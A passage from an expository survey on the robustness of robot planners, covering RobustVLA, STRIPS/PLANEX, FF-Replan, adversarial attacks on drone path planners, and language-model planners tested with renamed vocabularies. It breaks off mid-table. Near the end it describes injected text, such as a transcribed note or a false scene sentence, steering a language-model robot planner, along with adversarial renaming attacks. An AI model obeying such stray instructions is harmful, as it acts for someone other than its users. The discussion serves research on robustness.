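In 2025, two unrelated teams each published a training method called RobustVLA. The one by Guo and colleagues uses only imitation, without practice runs. It searches for the small change to the demonstrated movement that most increases the flow-matching loss, and trains the model on both the original and the altered movement. It also alters the images and instructions and trains the model to produce the same movement, since the task has not changed.

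To decide which input perturbation *i* to practise next, they treat the choice as a gambler's choice between slot machines and pick the one with the highest value of:

*r*ᵢ + √( log *n* ÷ *n*ᵢ )

*r*ᵢ is how much perturbation *i* raises the loss, *n*ᵢ is how often the method has tried it, and *n* is the total number of tries. The method concentrates on harmful perturbations but occasionally returns to ones it has rarely tried.

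This raised π0's average success over the 17 perturbations from 62.6% to 76.6%, while its success without perturbations barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.5%. Choosing input perturbations at random gave 61.8%, which was no improvement. BYOVLA, an earlier method that uses large external models to paint over distracting parts of the image, averaged just 64.0%. It helped only with image perturbations and took about 50 times as long to run.

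The gains averaged 17.2 points for perturbations of the inputs but only 8.0 for those that disturb the movement. With dead pixels, success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. With pushes on the arm, which were not in the training, it rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. The overall average therefore reflects protection against familiar perturbations more than general robustness.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in their own *RobustVLA*, use reinforcement learning instead, with noisy observations and commands during practice. They add two penalties, which they derive from a limit on how much reward such noise can cost:

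lost reward ≤ constant × *H* *L*r *L*f^*H* × ( *ε*offline + Σ*δ*ᵢ + *λε*s + *σ*√*d* )

The terms in the brackets are the error left over from imitation, the sum of the changes that each training update makes to the policy, the policy's sensitivity *λ* times the observation error *ε*s, and the noise *σ* in the *d* numbers of a command. One penalty reduces *λ*, much like the smoothness penalty for walking robots, and the other keeps each update small.

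The factor in front of the brackets depends on the number of steps *H* and on *L*r and *L*f, which limit how fast the reward and the next state can change. If small differences in the state can grow by 5% per step, *L*f^*H* reaches about 46,000 after 220 steps. This bound, like the one for walking robots, is therefore too loose to predict actual performance. Zhang and colleagues report that the method is significantly more robust than earlier ones, but it needs many practice runs, which the imitation-based method avoids.

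### Tests on real arms

Guo and colleagues also tested their method on a real FR5 arm in four tasks, such as placing bread on a plate, with 25 demonstrations for each. They shone a neon light on the scene, disturbed the motor calibration and gave spoken instructions in dialect through a speech recogniser. They added the image noise in software and left out strong pushes, which could have damaged the arm.

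Every method succeeded in all clean runs. Under perturbation, the model with robust training had a success rate 65.6 percentage points higher than π0, whose gripper missed bowls or knocked them over. More demonstrations narrowed the gap. When the task was to pick up a blue bowl, π0's success rate rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, while the robust version's rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. The differences are large, but they come from one arm and a few simple tasks, and the team that designed the method also chose the perturbations.

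Morgan and colleagues checked their simulator against a real arm. They trained ACT on five of the tasks and ran each one 20 times under seven conditions, including a clean one. Simulated success explained about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49). Relative robustness carried over better, with an average difference of 12.3 percentage points between simulation and reality. An engineer could use the simulator to predict roughly which perturbations will hurt performance, but not how often the arm will succeed. The check covered only ACT, so it is unclear whether the same holds for a large pretrained model such as π0.5.

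## Symbolic planners that act on a wrong or outdated model of the world

Unlike a VLA model, a symbolic planner works from explicit facts and rules, so after a failed task a person can often find the fact or rule that was wrong. The planner can't find the error on its own because it checks its plan only against those same facts and rules.

### The mug task in PDDL

Symbolic planners usually read problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A problem consists of the possible actions, the facts that are true at the start, and a goal. In the style of PDDL, picking up the mug looks like this:

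```
(:action pick-up-mug
  :precondition (and (robot-at cupboard) (door-open)
                     (mug-in cupboard) (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (holding-mug)
               (not (mug-in cupboard)) (not (gripper-empty))))
```

The whole errand needs four kinds of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a place | Robot is somewhere else | Robot at the new place | Robot at the old place |
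| Open the door | Robot at cupboard, gripper empty | Door open | Nothing |
| Pick up the mug | Robot at cupboard, door open, mug in cupboard, gripper empty | Holding mug | Mug in cupboard, gripper empty |
| Put down the mug | Robot at table, holding mug | Mug on table, gripper empty | Holding mug |

At the start, the robot is at its charging dock, the mug is in the cupboard and the gripper is empty. The goal is "mug on table".

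A planner can find the plan by working backwards from the goal. Only putting the mug down makes the goal true, and the robot can do that only when it is at the table with the mug in its gripper. Only picking the mug up gets it into the gripper, which requires the robot to be at the cupboard with the door open. The starting facts don't include an open door, so the plan must include opening it. The full plan is to drive to the cupboard, open the door, pick up the mug, drive to the table and put the mug down.

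A planner is sound if every plan it returns passes a simple check. Let *s*₀ be the set of starting facts. Each action *a*ᵢ turns one set of facts into the next:

*s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ₋₁, minus the facts that *a*ᵢ makes false, plus the facts that *a*ᵢ makes true

The plan is correct if the preconditions of every *a*ᵢ are in *s*ᵢ₋₁ and the goal is in the last set. This guarantees success only in the model. The plan will also work on the actual mug if the starting facts are true, the actions work as the rules describe, and nobody else changes anything in the meantime.

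### Four ways to break the plan

Suppose the gripper is wet from rinsing plates and can't hold the mug. The pick-up rule has no precondition that the gripper be dry, so the five-step plan still passes the check, and the mug slips. Planning again from the same rules gives the same plan. This can happen whether a person or a language model wrote the rules, because a file with a missing precondition is still valid PDDL.

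The starting facts can also be wrong. These planners normally treat any fact missing from the list as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. Engineers then don't have to list everything that is not in the kitchen, but a missed detection becomes a false fact. If the detector misses the mug, the planner finds no plan, and the robot can report that. But if it misses a vase on the table, the planner treats the table as clear and returns a plan that pushes the mug into the vase. This error is likely when images are degraded, because degradation mostly causes missed detections.

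Even a low miss rate can leave the planner's object list incomplete when a task depends on many objects. If the task needs 20 objects and the detector misses each one 2% of the time, independently of the others, the list is complete in only about 67% of cases (0.98²⁰).

Facts that were true when planning began can become false before the robot finishes its task. For example, someone may shut a cupboard door just after the robot has opened it, or take away a mug it needs.

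Finally, a planner can fail even with a perfect model if the problem is too large. With 30 objects that can each be in any of 10 places, there are 10³⁰ possible arrangements. Good planners examine only a tiny fraction of them, but the search can still take more time than the robot has.

### Shakey's triangle tables

Researchers met these problems as soon as they connected a planner to a real robot. Shakey, a mobile robot built at the Stanford Research Institute, pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS planned its actions using preconditions and lists of facts to add and delete, much as in the mug example. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a second program, PLANEX, that supervised execution and repeated parts of the plan that had failed.

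Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, note that many execution problems would disappear if the robot made a whole new plan after every step. They rejected this as too costly. Instead, PLANEX stored each plan in a triangle table, which records the facts that each step supplies and the later steps that rely on them. From the table it could read off, for any step, the facts that must be true for the rest of the plan to work from there. Fikes and colleagues call such a set of facts a kernel. These are the kernels for the mug plan, starting from the goal:

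| Facts that must be true | What the robot does next |
|---|---|
| Mug on table | Stops, because the task is done |
| Robot at table, holding mug | Puts down the mug |
| Holding mug | Drives to the table |
| Robot at cupboard, door open, mug in cupboard, gripper empty | Picks up the mug |
| Robot at cupboard, mug in cupboard, gripper empty | Opens the door |
| Mug in cupboard, gripper empty | Drives to the cupboard |

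After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the top and acts on the first one that is true. If someone has shut the door again, the first true kernel is the fifth row, and the robot reopens the door. If someone hands the robot the mug, the robot skips ahead and drives to the table. If the mug is now in the sink, no kernel is true, and STRIPS has to make a new plan.

The stored plans contained variables instead of particular objects, so PLANEX could adapt them to some extent. In one of the paper's examples, the robot finds the door to its target room locked, and PLANEX reuses the first part of the plan to send it through another room. Checking from the goal backwards also let PLANEX skip unnecessary detours that STRIPS had put into a plan. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, presents a method from the 2026 AAAI conference that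 builds on two of the paper's ideas, variables and reasoning backwards from a goal. Its author claims the method learns policies that outperform the current best in planning.

Monitoring handles the shut door well, but only if the robot's sensors detect it, because PLANEX checks the kernels against the robot's model and not against the kitchen itself. Monitoring doesn't help with the wet gripper. When the mug slips back onto the shelf, the kernel for picking it up is still true, so under these rules the robot would keep repeating the same grasp.

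### A new plan after every surprise

By 2004, planners had become fast enough for robots to replan whenever something went wrong. That year's International Probabilistic Planning Competition used a version of PDDL in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a probability. A server simulated the world, sent each planner the current state and waited for its next action. Each planner had 15 minutes to make up to 30 attempts at each problem.

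Most entrants reasoned about the probabilities, but the winner, *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007), removed them from the problem. It passed the simplified version to FF, an ordinary planner, and followed the resulting plan. If the server returned an unexpected state, FF-Replan made a new plan from there. In effect, it used a deliberately wrong model and relied on replanning to correct the errors.

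The winning version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. This fails badly when success is rare but the robot can keep trying. In one travel problem, every journey had to end with an action that had a very small chance of success, so the simplified model contained no way to arrive, and the program failed all 30 attempts. A later version treats each possible outcome as a separate action, as if the robot could choose which outcome occurs, and it succeeded in all 30.

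Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version on the nine domains, or types of problem, from the 2006 competition. It was not an official entry, but it did better than the winner, FPG. The table averages their results over two groups of domains. A dead end is a state from which the robot cannot reach the goal.

| Domains in 2006 | FF-Replan | FPG |
|---|---|---|
| Four without dead ends | 94.9% | 57.7% |
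| Five with dead ends | 62.0% | 50.2% |

FF-Replan's lead shrank from 37 points to 12 when dead ends were possible. In a block-stacking domain, its solutions averaged 73 actions, compared with 37 for FOALP, which solved every problem there. FF-Replan also took a long time to plan for the larger stacking problems, partly because it reused nothing from its previous plans.

### Errors that can't be undone

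*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) identifies when a planner loses crucial information by ignoring probabilities. According to a summary in the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), this happens if there are several routes to the goal, the choice of action affects which route the robot ends up on, and a better choice would make a dead end less likely while keeping the goal within reach.

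Their example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to bring the ladder back, while climbing down without it has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Both of FF-Replan's simplified models contain a successful climb, which looks like the best plan because it takes fewer steps. Replanning cannot help after a fatal fall. One repair is to give each outcome a cost of −log(probability) instead of 1. The climb then costs −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help costs nothing because every step is certain. This correction still gives suboptimal plans on many other problems.

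Two nearly identical driving problems in the 2004 competition provide a good test of the argument. In both, the car could get a flat tyre, and only one of the two routes had spare tyres along it. In the easier problem, a driver without a spare could call a breakdown service, and FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts. In the harder one, a flat tyre without a spare was a dead end, and FF-Replan reached the goal in only 7 of 30. Another entrant succeeded in all 30 attempts at both problems, so the harder one could be solved reliably.

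But reasoning about probabilities is not enough by itself. In a 2004 problem where putting down a block could destroy the table, FF-Replan succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts, but the only other planner to succeed at all was its own earlier version. Yoon and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's good results on some dead-end domains in 2006 to its speed on large problems, and concede that many of those problems didn't require much care.

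Whether replanning is enough for a robot depends on what happens after a mistake. If each grasp works 60% of the time and the mug slips back onto the shelf when a grasp fails, the robot will pick it up within three attempts with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the mug breaks when it falls, the probability stays at 60% however quickly the robot replans. A planner that compares risks before acting could choose to dry the gripper first. Yoon and colleagues tried a simple version of this, in which the planner simulates each possible action many times before choosing one, using FF-Replan to select the actions that follow. This significantly improved results on the 2006 version of the exploding blocks problem, but it depends on having the right probabilities.

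### Planning for several possible models

An engineer may suspect that a rule is incomplete without knowing what is missing. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) lets the engineer mark preconditions and effects as merely possible and give each one a probability. With *K* such entries, there are 2^*K* candidate models, one for each combination. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the models in which it works:

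robustness(π) = sum of P(*D*ᵢ) over all candidate models *D*ᵢ in which π reaches the goal

The paper assumes the entries are independent, so P(*D*ᵢ) is a product of their individual probabilities. Suppose picking up the mug requires a dry gripper with probability 0.5 and an empty mug with probability 0.5. There are then four candidate models (neither is required, only the dry gripper, only the empty mug, or both), each with probability 0.25. Suppose also that drying the gripper and emptying the mug each take one step and always work.

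| Plan | Works unless the grasp requires | Robustness | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug as it is | A dry gripper or an empty mug | 0.25 | 5 |
| Dry the gripper first | An empty mug | 0.5 | 6 |
| Empty the mug first | A dry gripper | 0.5 | 6 |
| Do both | Nothing more | 1 | 7 |

Drying the gripper and emptying the mug raise the chance of success from 25% to 100%. With other probabilities, one of these steps may be nearly enough. If a dry gripper is required with probability 0.9 and an empty mug with probability 0.1, drying the gripper alone gives a robustness of 0.9, while emptying the mug alone gives only 0.1.

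Whether a robot should plan this way or simply retry depends on whether the error can be undone. If a failed grasp leaves the mug on the shelf, the robot can start with the five-step plan and learn from the result. A failure rules out the model in which neither precaution is required and leaves the other three with a probability of one third each. If a failed grasp breaks the mug, the robot has to include any precautions in its first plan.

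Twenty uncertain entries already give about a million possible models, and the planner also needs a source for the probabilities. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) generates a weighted set of candidate models from examples, then searches for the plan most likely to succeed across the set. All such methods cover only the gaps included in the set. If nobody lists the wet gripper, the planner treats the five-step plan as safe. Domain randomization has a similar limit, since it protects a walking robot only against conditions that an engineer thought to vary.

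### Path planners that get stuck

A step such as "drive to the table" still needs a path through the room. Many robots find one with an optimization-based planner, which begins with a rough path and improves it in small steps. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, write the problem as:

minimise over paths *x*: *w*d *J*d(*x*) + *w*c *J*c(*x*, *a*)

*J*d is lower for smoother paths, *J*c is higher for paths that come too close to obstacles, *w*d and *w*c are weights, and *a* contains the obstacles' positions. How easily the planner finds the minimum depends on the shape of this function. Each step leads towards the bottom if the function curves equally in all directions, like a round bowl, but in a long, narrow trough the steps tend to point the wrong way and progress is slow. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to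 the smallest, measures how narrow the trough is.

Another robot in the room is also an obstacle, so it can change *a* just by moving. Vemprala and Kapoor simulated a robot that interfered with a drone's path planner in this way. The robot had no access to the planner's formula and could not fly faster than the drone. It watched for changes in the drone's direction, which suggest that the drone is avoiding something, and moved towards the opposite side. The table shows how often the drone reached its goal in a room full of obstacles, with 100 trials per setting.

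| Planner and solver | Weight on avoiding obstacles | Without attacker | With attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% |
| Loco, BFGS | Raised | 99% | 53% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Raised | 100% | 52% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Raised | 100% | 44% |

When the second robot flew in a random straight line instead, the drone reached its goal 90% of the time, so most of the failures under attack resulted from the attacker's choice of position.

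With the default Loco planner, the drone hit a fixed obstacle in 90 of the 100 trials and never hit the attacker. The planner had an accurate map of the fixed obstacles and the attacker's exact position, so a wrong model of the world can't explain the crashes. This kind of planner only adds a penalty for a collision, and a search that gets stuck can end on a path through an obstacle. A sound symbolic planner with the same facts would reject any plan that broke one of its rules, though it might take too long to find a valid one.

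Raising the weight on avoiding obstacles helped a great deal, but the drone still failed in about half the trials. In the emptier of the two simulated rooms, crashes were rare, and the attack mainly made planning take more steps. That could still be dangerous for a drone that must have a new path within a fixed time. Vemprala and Kapoor used a simplified simulation of flight and did not test a real drone. They suggest that planners which choose from ready-made movements might resist the attack, but they didn't test this.

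### What the planning competitions test

Symbolic planning has had shared benchmarks for longer than most robotics methods have. *The 2014 International Planning Competition* (Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues, 2015) describes the eighth competition in the series, which had separate parts for deterministic planning, learning and probabilistic planning. Such competitions are a good test of whether a planner can handle large problems in limited time. The probabilistic ones also test how well it performs when actions have unlucky outcomes, and later ones included more problems in which mistakes cannot be undone.

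In the 2004 and 2006 planning competitions, the server simulated the world from the planner's own rules, so even unexpected outcomes were ones those rules listed as possible. The competitions therefore did not test what happens when the model is wrong, such as when a rule lacks a precondition or the detector has overlooked an object.

A benchmark for wrong models could keep the simulator's rules fixed and damage only the planner's copy. It could delete one, three or five preconditions, remove a growing share of the starting facts, or move objects while the robot is acting. Comparing success with the intact and damaged copies would give a clean score, a perturbed score and a relative robustness, as for a detector. Each test would also need a version with dead ends and one without, like the two driving problems of 2004, because otherwise a planner that retries until it succeeds would look as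 robust as one that avoids the mistake.

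## Language models on planning puzzles with renamed objects and actions

A symbolic planner treats "mug" only as a label. It checks whether a label in one rule matches a label in another, so replacing "mug" with "xq7" throughout a kitchen problem would still produce the same plan. A large language model has been trained on a lot of text about mugs, so its answer may depend on the word. Researchers test this by renaming the objects and actions in planning problems and comparing the model's success rates before and after.

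### Three blocks in two vocabularies

The usual test problem is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose a red block (a) is on a blue block (b), a yellow block (c) stands next to them, and the goal is to have blue on yellow. The plan takes four steps:

| Ordinary words | Misleading words |
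|---|---|
| Unstack red from blue | Feast object a from object b |
| Put down red | Succumb object a |
| Pick up blue | Attack object b |
| Stack blue on yellow | Overcome object b from object c |

The facts get new names too. "Red is on blue" becomes "object a craves object b", a block with nothing on top is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". The prompt states every rule in these words. For example, an object must be a province and a planet, and there must be harmony, before it can be attacked. Anyone who follows the rules can still solve the puzzle. Another version replaces the names with random strings.

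A symbolic planner searches the same way under all three vocabularies if the renaming is consistent. If a language model does worse on the renamed version, the drop measures how much it relies on familiar wording.

### PlanBench and the early failures

The misleading words come from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark with eight kinds of task. A model has to write a plan, find an optimal plan, check a given plan, predict the result of a series of actions, recognise a reworded goal, reuse part of an old plan, replan after an unexpected change, and continue a pattern from earlier plans.

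The software creates each problem in PDDL, the formal language of symbolic planners, and translates it into English with fixed templates. The model answers with one action per line. A parser turns the lines back into formal actions, and a program called VAL checks them against the rules and the goal. Any valid plan counts as correct, even if it is longer than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 got credit for a six-step plan that included a needless block move, although four steps were enough.

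In results that are now out of date, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It correctly predicted the result of a series of actions in only 31.8% of cases, though it solved 76.8% of problems when the goal was the same as in an example but listed in a different order. It solved 4.3% of the planning problems when the names were misleading and 2% when they were random.

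In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested both in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* OpenAI had trained these models to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows their results alongside GPT-4's. The figure for o1-mini on random names comes from an extended study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024). Fast Downward is a symbolic planner.

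| Solver | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 received a worked example and the o1 models did not, so small differences between their results mean little. The change from GPT-4 to o1-preview is far too large for this difference in prompting to explain. Even so, o1-preview's relative robustness was only 54% with misleading names and 38% with random ones.

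Even with ordinary words, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 longer problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. The researchers also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding an impossible goal, such as requiring the yellow block to be on the blue block and the blue block on the yellow one. The model correctly labelled 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19, and gave a full plan for the other 54. With random names, it correctly labelled only 16, and it also labelled 11.5% of solvable problems as impossible.

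o1-preview spent an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary problem, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second. Running a hundred problems cost $42 with o1-preview, compared with $1.80 with GPT-4.

### Frontier models against LAMA

The conclusion that language models can't plan no longer holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares several generations of models with LAMA, a standard symbolic planner, and with DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The newest model tested is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026.

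Each of the eight domains had 45 newly generated problems, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The problems are much harder than PlanBench's. Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some of LAMA's plans exceed 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The symbolic planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. For the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

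| Solver | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 100% |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 100% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners, and with random names it still solved 27 more than LAMA. Renaming reduced its total by 14. Some of that drop could be chance, since its score rose by four in one domain, but it fell in the other seven.

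The language model's lead over LAMA depends on the choice of domains. It solved 45 problems to LAMA's 15 in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts, and 44 to 18 in Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches. Plans in both domains repeat similar actions many times. LAMA won in four of the eight domains, including Rovers, where several vehicles share the work of collecting samples and images (34 to 16). LAMA would have led overall if the benchmark had included more problems like those in Rovers.

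The totals also count two kinds of failure equally. When a sound symbolic planner fails, it has run out of time or memory and returns no plan, while a language model may return a plan that doesn't work. For a robot, a faulty plan is worse than no plan unless something checks it first. LAMA also runs on one processor core and usually takes seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GB of graphics memory.

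Names chosen to make a model fail can lower its success rate more than random names do. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) tested this adversarial renaming by searching for such names. On small Blocksworld problems, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 89% of the time with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the searched names. On a simpler task, picking up a key and opening a door with it, its success rates were 83%, 73% and 14%. The searched names also caused failures in o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was not used in the search. The paper did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model's relative robustness of 94% applies only to random names.

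### Retrieval or a harder reading task

Valmeekam and colleagues took GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on renamed problems as a sign that it had been matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning. They argued that changing the names should not affect a program that reasons from the rules.

A more charitable explanation is that the new names make the puzzles harder to follow. A person who had to remember that "feast" means lifting one block off another would probably also work more slowly and make more mistakes, even without having memorised any plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps meaningful names in its benchmark for a related reason. It argues that renaming would test symbol manipulation, whereas the claims about language models concern planning in natural language.

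When Valmeekam and colleagues included a translation of the misleading names in the prompt, GPT-4's success rate rose only to 10%, compared with 34.3% when the puzzles used ordinary words. This suggests that difficulty understanding the new names does not fully explain GPT-4's failures.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are less clear. Obadinma and Zhu asked it to work out what the searched names meant before planning, in a task where an agent has to go to a given object. It recovered most of the meanings, even for names that had made it fail. When the researchers rewrote the task in the recovered words, it planned well. So it could decipher the names and plan, but often not both at once. Rewriting would help under either explanation, because it restores the familiar patterns and also leaves nothing to decipher. The experiment does rule out the possibility that the names were simply too obscure.

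The amount of reasoning a model writes is another clue to whether new names merely slow it down. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning on renamed problems, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, as would be expected if it were slowed down but still following the rules. On the go-to-object task, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained about 61 self-corrections per problem, such as "wait", with ordinary names, but only four with the searched names that made it fail. More self-corrections would be expected if the vocabulary were the only difficulty. The pattern was weaker on Blocksworld, with 45 self-corrections for ordinary names and 43 for the names that made it fail.

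A model might also recognise a famous puzzle under its new names and recall how to solve it. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile and Transport in its reasoning from their structure alone, but never the other four domains. If it depended on recognition, renaming should have reduced its score much more in the four domains it didn't identify. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. It may have used memories that don't appear in its written reasoning, but this is the best evidence so far that a frontier model can plan without recalling the puzzle.

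Recognising the puzzle may not be enough for a weaker model either. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) changed the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems in stages and tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, at each stage. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with no names changed to 47.5% with half changed and 40.0% with all changed. Most of the drop had therefore happened by the halfway stage, when the puzzle should still be easy to recognise. The additional failures came from malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. With only 40 problems, the intermediate figures are rough.

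Retrieval therefore seems to explain GPT-4's results well but not those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose small loss and extra effort more likely reflect the difficulty of reading the renamed problems. DeepSeek-R1 is somewhere in between. None of these studies reports how well people solve the renamed problems, so they don't show whether a careful human would lose more or less than 6%.

### Sending the plan back with its errors

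Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, and a program can do it without error. Suppose a model answers the three-block problem with "unstack red from blue, pick up blue, stack blue on yellow". A plan checker finds that the second step is impossible because the hand still holds the red block. It reports the error to the model, which tries again. This repeats until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

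Valmeekam and colleagues used such a loop with o1-preview on their hardest problems. On the 110 long Blocksworld problems, success rose from about 24% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and the cost of running the model rose from $52 to $139. In Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes around a grid and can get them permanently stuck, success rose only from 12.7% to 43.6%. The weaker o1-mini improved from 0.9% to 10% on the long Blocksworld problems.

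Some of the gain comes from having more attempts. Seven independent attempts with a 24% chance each would succeed at least once in about 85% of cases, even without feedback. But the attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails on a hard problem will often fail on it again. In Sokoban, seven independent attempts would have given a success rate of about 61%, well above the measured 43.6%. The study didn't include retries without error messages, so we can't tell how much the messages helped.

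Like a symbolic planner, a checker can't detect an error in its own rules. If a problem has no solution, the checker can't detect that either, and would reject each plan the model proposed until the attempts ran out.

### Leaving the search to a symbolic planner

Instead of searching for a plan itself, the language model can translate the puzzle into a formal problem for a solver. The risk is then in the translation, where the model may leave out a precondition.

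*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models on writing PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Some could write actions to complete a set of rules. The paper concludes that models may help turn instructions into formal problems, a much weaker claim than that they can do so reliably without supervision.

Obadinma and Zhu tested both repairs under renaming. They allowed three rounds with the checker. They used LLMFP for the formal version, where the model writes the task as an optimisation problem instead of in PDDL, along with the code to solve it. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's success rates.

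| Task | Method | Ordinary names | Random words | Searched names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Model alone | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | With plan checker | 92% | 80% | 76% |
| Blocksworld | Model writes formal problem | 72% | 36% | 30% |
| Key and door | Model alone | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Key and door | With plan checker | 85% | 75% | 27% |
| Key and door | Model writes formal problem | 98% | 93% | 3% |

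The checker's error messages are of limited use to a model that can't relate them to the puzzle. The checker more than doubled success on Blocksworld with the searched names but left the key-and-door task at 27%. It raised o4-mini's success on Blocksworld with the same names only from 40% to 44%.

On the key-and-door task, having the model write a formal problem for a solver worked best with ordinary names (98% success) and worst with names found by search (3%). The names affect the model that writes the solver's input, not the solver itself. On Blocksworld, this method did worse than the model alone under every vocabulary. The results apply to one such method and to models from 2025, and a stronger model might make fewer translation errors.

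Language models do better at the narrower task of matching names. *EvoPlan* (2026) includes a version of Blocksworld in which the rules use new names but the goal still uses the old ones. Fast Downward solves none of these problems, because no action produces a fact with the name used in the goal. *EvoPlan* has a language model match the two sets of names in a single call, then runs a loop in which the model proposes plans and a program checks them. This solved 98% to 100% of the problems. However, the checker relies on the model's matching, so if the model had paired "on" with the wrong name, the checker would have accepted a plan for the wrong goal.

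## Robot task planners given reworded instructions or false scene descriptions

The Blocksworld puzzles gave the language model a complete and correct description of every block. On a robot, other software writes that description from camera images and the results of earlier actions. People can also phrase the same request in many ways. The plan can be wrong because the model misreads the request or because the description is false.

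### From a request to a movement

The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of four parts. A language model writes a plan, translation software turns each line into a command the robot can carry out, the hardware executes it, and a feedback loop reports the result to the model.

For the kitchen robot, the model's input might consist of:

- the request ("Bring a mug from the cupboard to the table");
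- a text description of the scene ("The cupboard is closed. It contains a white mug, a measuring cup and a bowl. The table is clear.");
- a list of permitted skills (go to, open, pick up, put down).

From this the model can write the familiar five-step plan. A small change to the input could lead it to write a different one:

| What changes | What the model receives | Possible wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
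| The user words the request differently | "Get me a cup from the cupboard and put it on the table" | Fetch the measuring cup |
| The detector misses the mug | "The cupboard contains a measuring cup and a bowl" | Fetch the bowl instead |
| The description contains a false sentence | "The white mug is in the dishwasher" | Drive to the dishwasher and open it |

A language model that fails on a reworded instruction has misread accurate text, whereas a false scene description can cause a failure even when the model reads it correctly. For example, if the description of a kitchen omits a mug that the task requires, the model may report that it has no plan, as a symbolic planner would, but it can also pick a substitute.

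### Commands and facts in one stream

A symbolic planner stores the goal and the starting facts in separate fields, so a fact can't be used as a goal. A language model receives the request, the scene description and the list of skills as one sequence of tokens. A heading such as "Scene:" is part of that sequence, so it doesn't reliably show where the words after it came from. Models learn in training to treat some passages as commands and others as information, but no rule in the software enforces the distinction.

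This leads to two kinds of error. The planner can treat stray text as a command. For example, the camera software may transcribe a note on the fridge asking someone to empty the bin, and the robot empties it. The planner can also treat a false statement as fact. Perfectly separating commands from information would prevent the first error but not the second, because a false statement such as "the white mug is in the dishwasher" already has the right form and appears where information belongs. Symbolic planners can make the second error too.

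### Reworded requests

In *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested VIMA with reworded instructions. VIMA receives an instruction and images and returns positions and rotation angles for a simulated arm, so it is closer to a VLA model than to a planner that writes out steps. They reworded the instructions for four tasks in four ways and ran 150 scenarios for each combination of task and rewording. The table gives the success rates.

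| Task | Original | Simple rewording | Longer wording | Other adjectives | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
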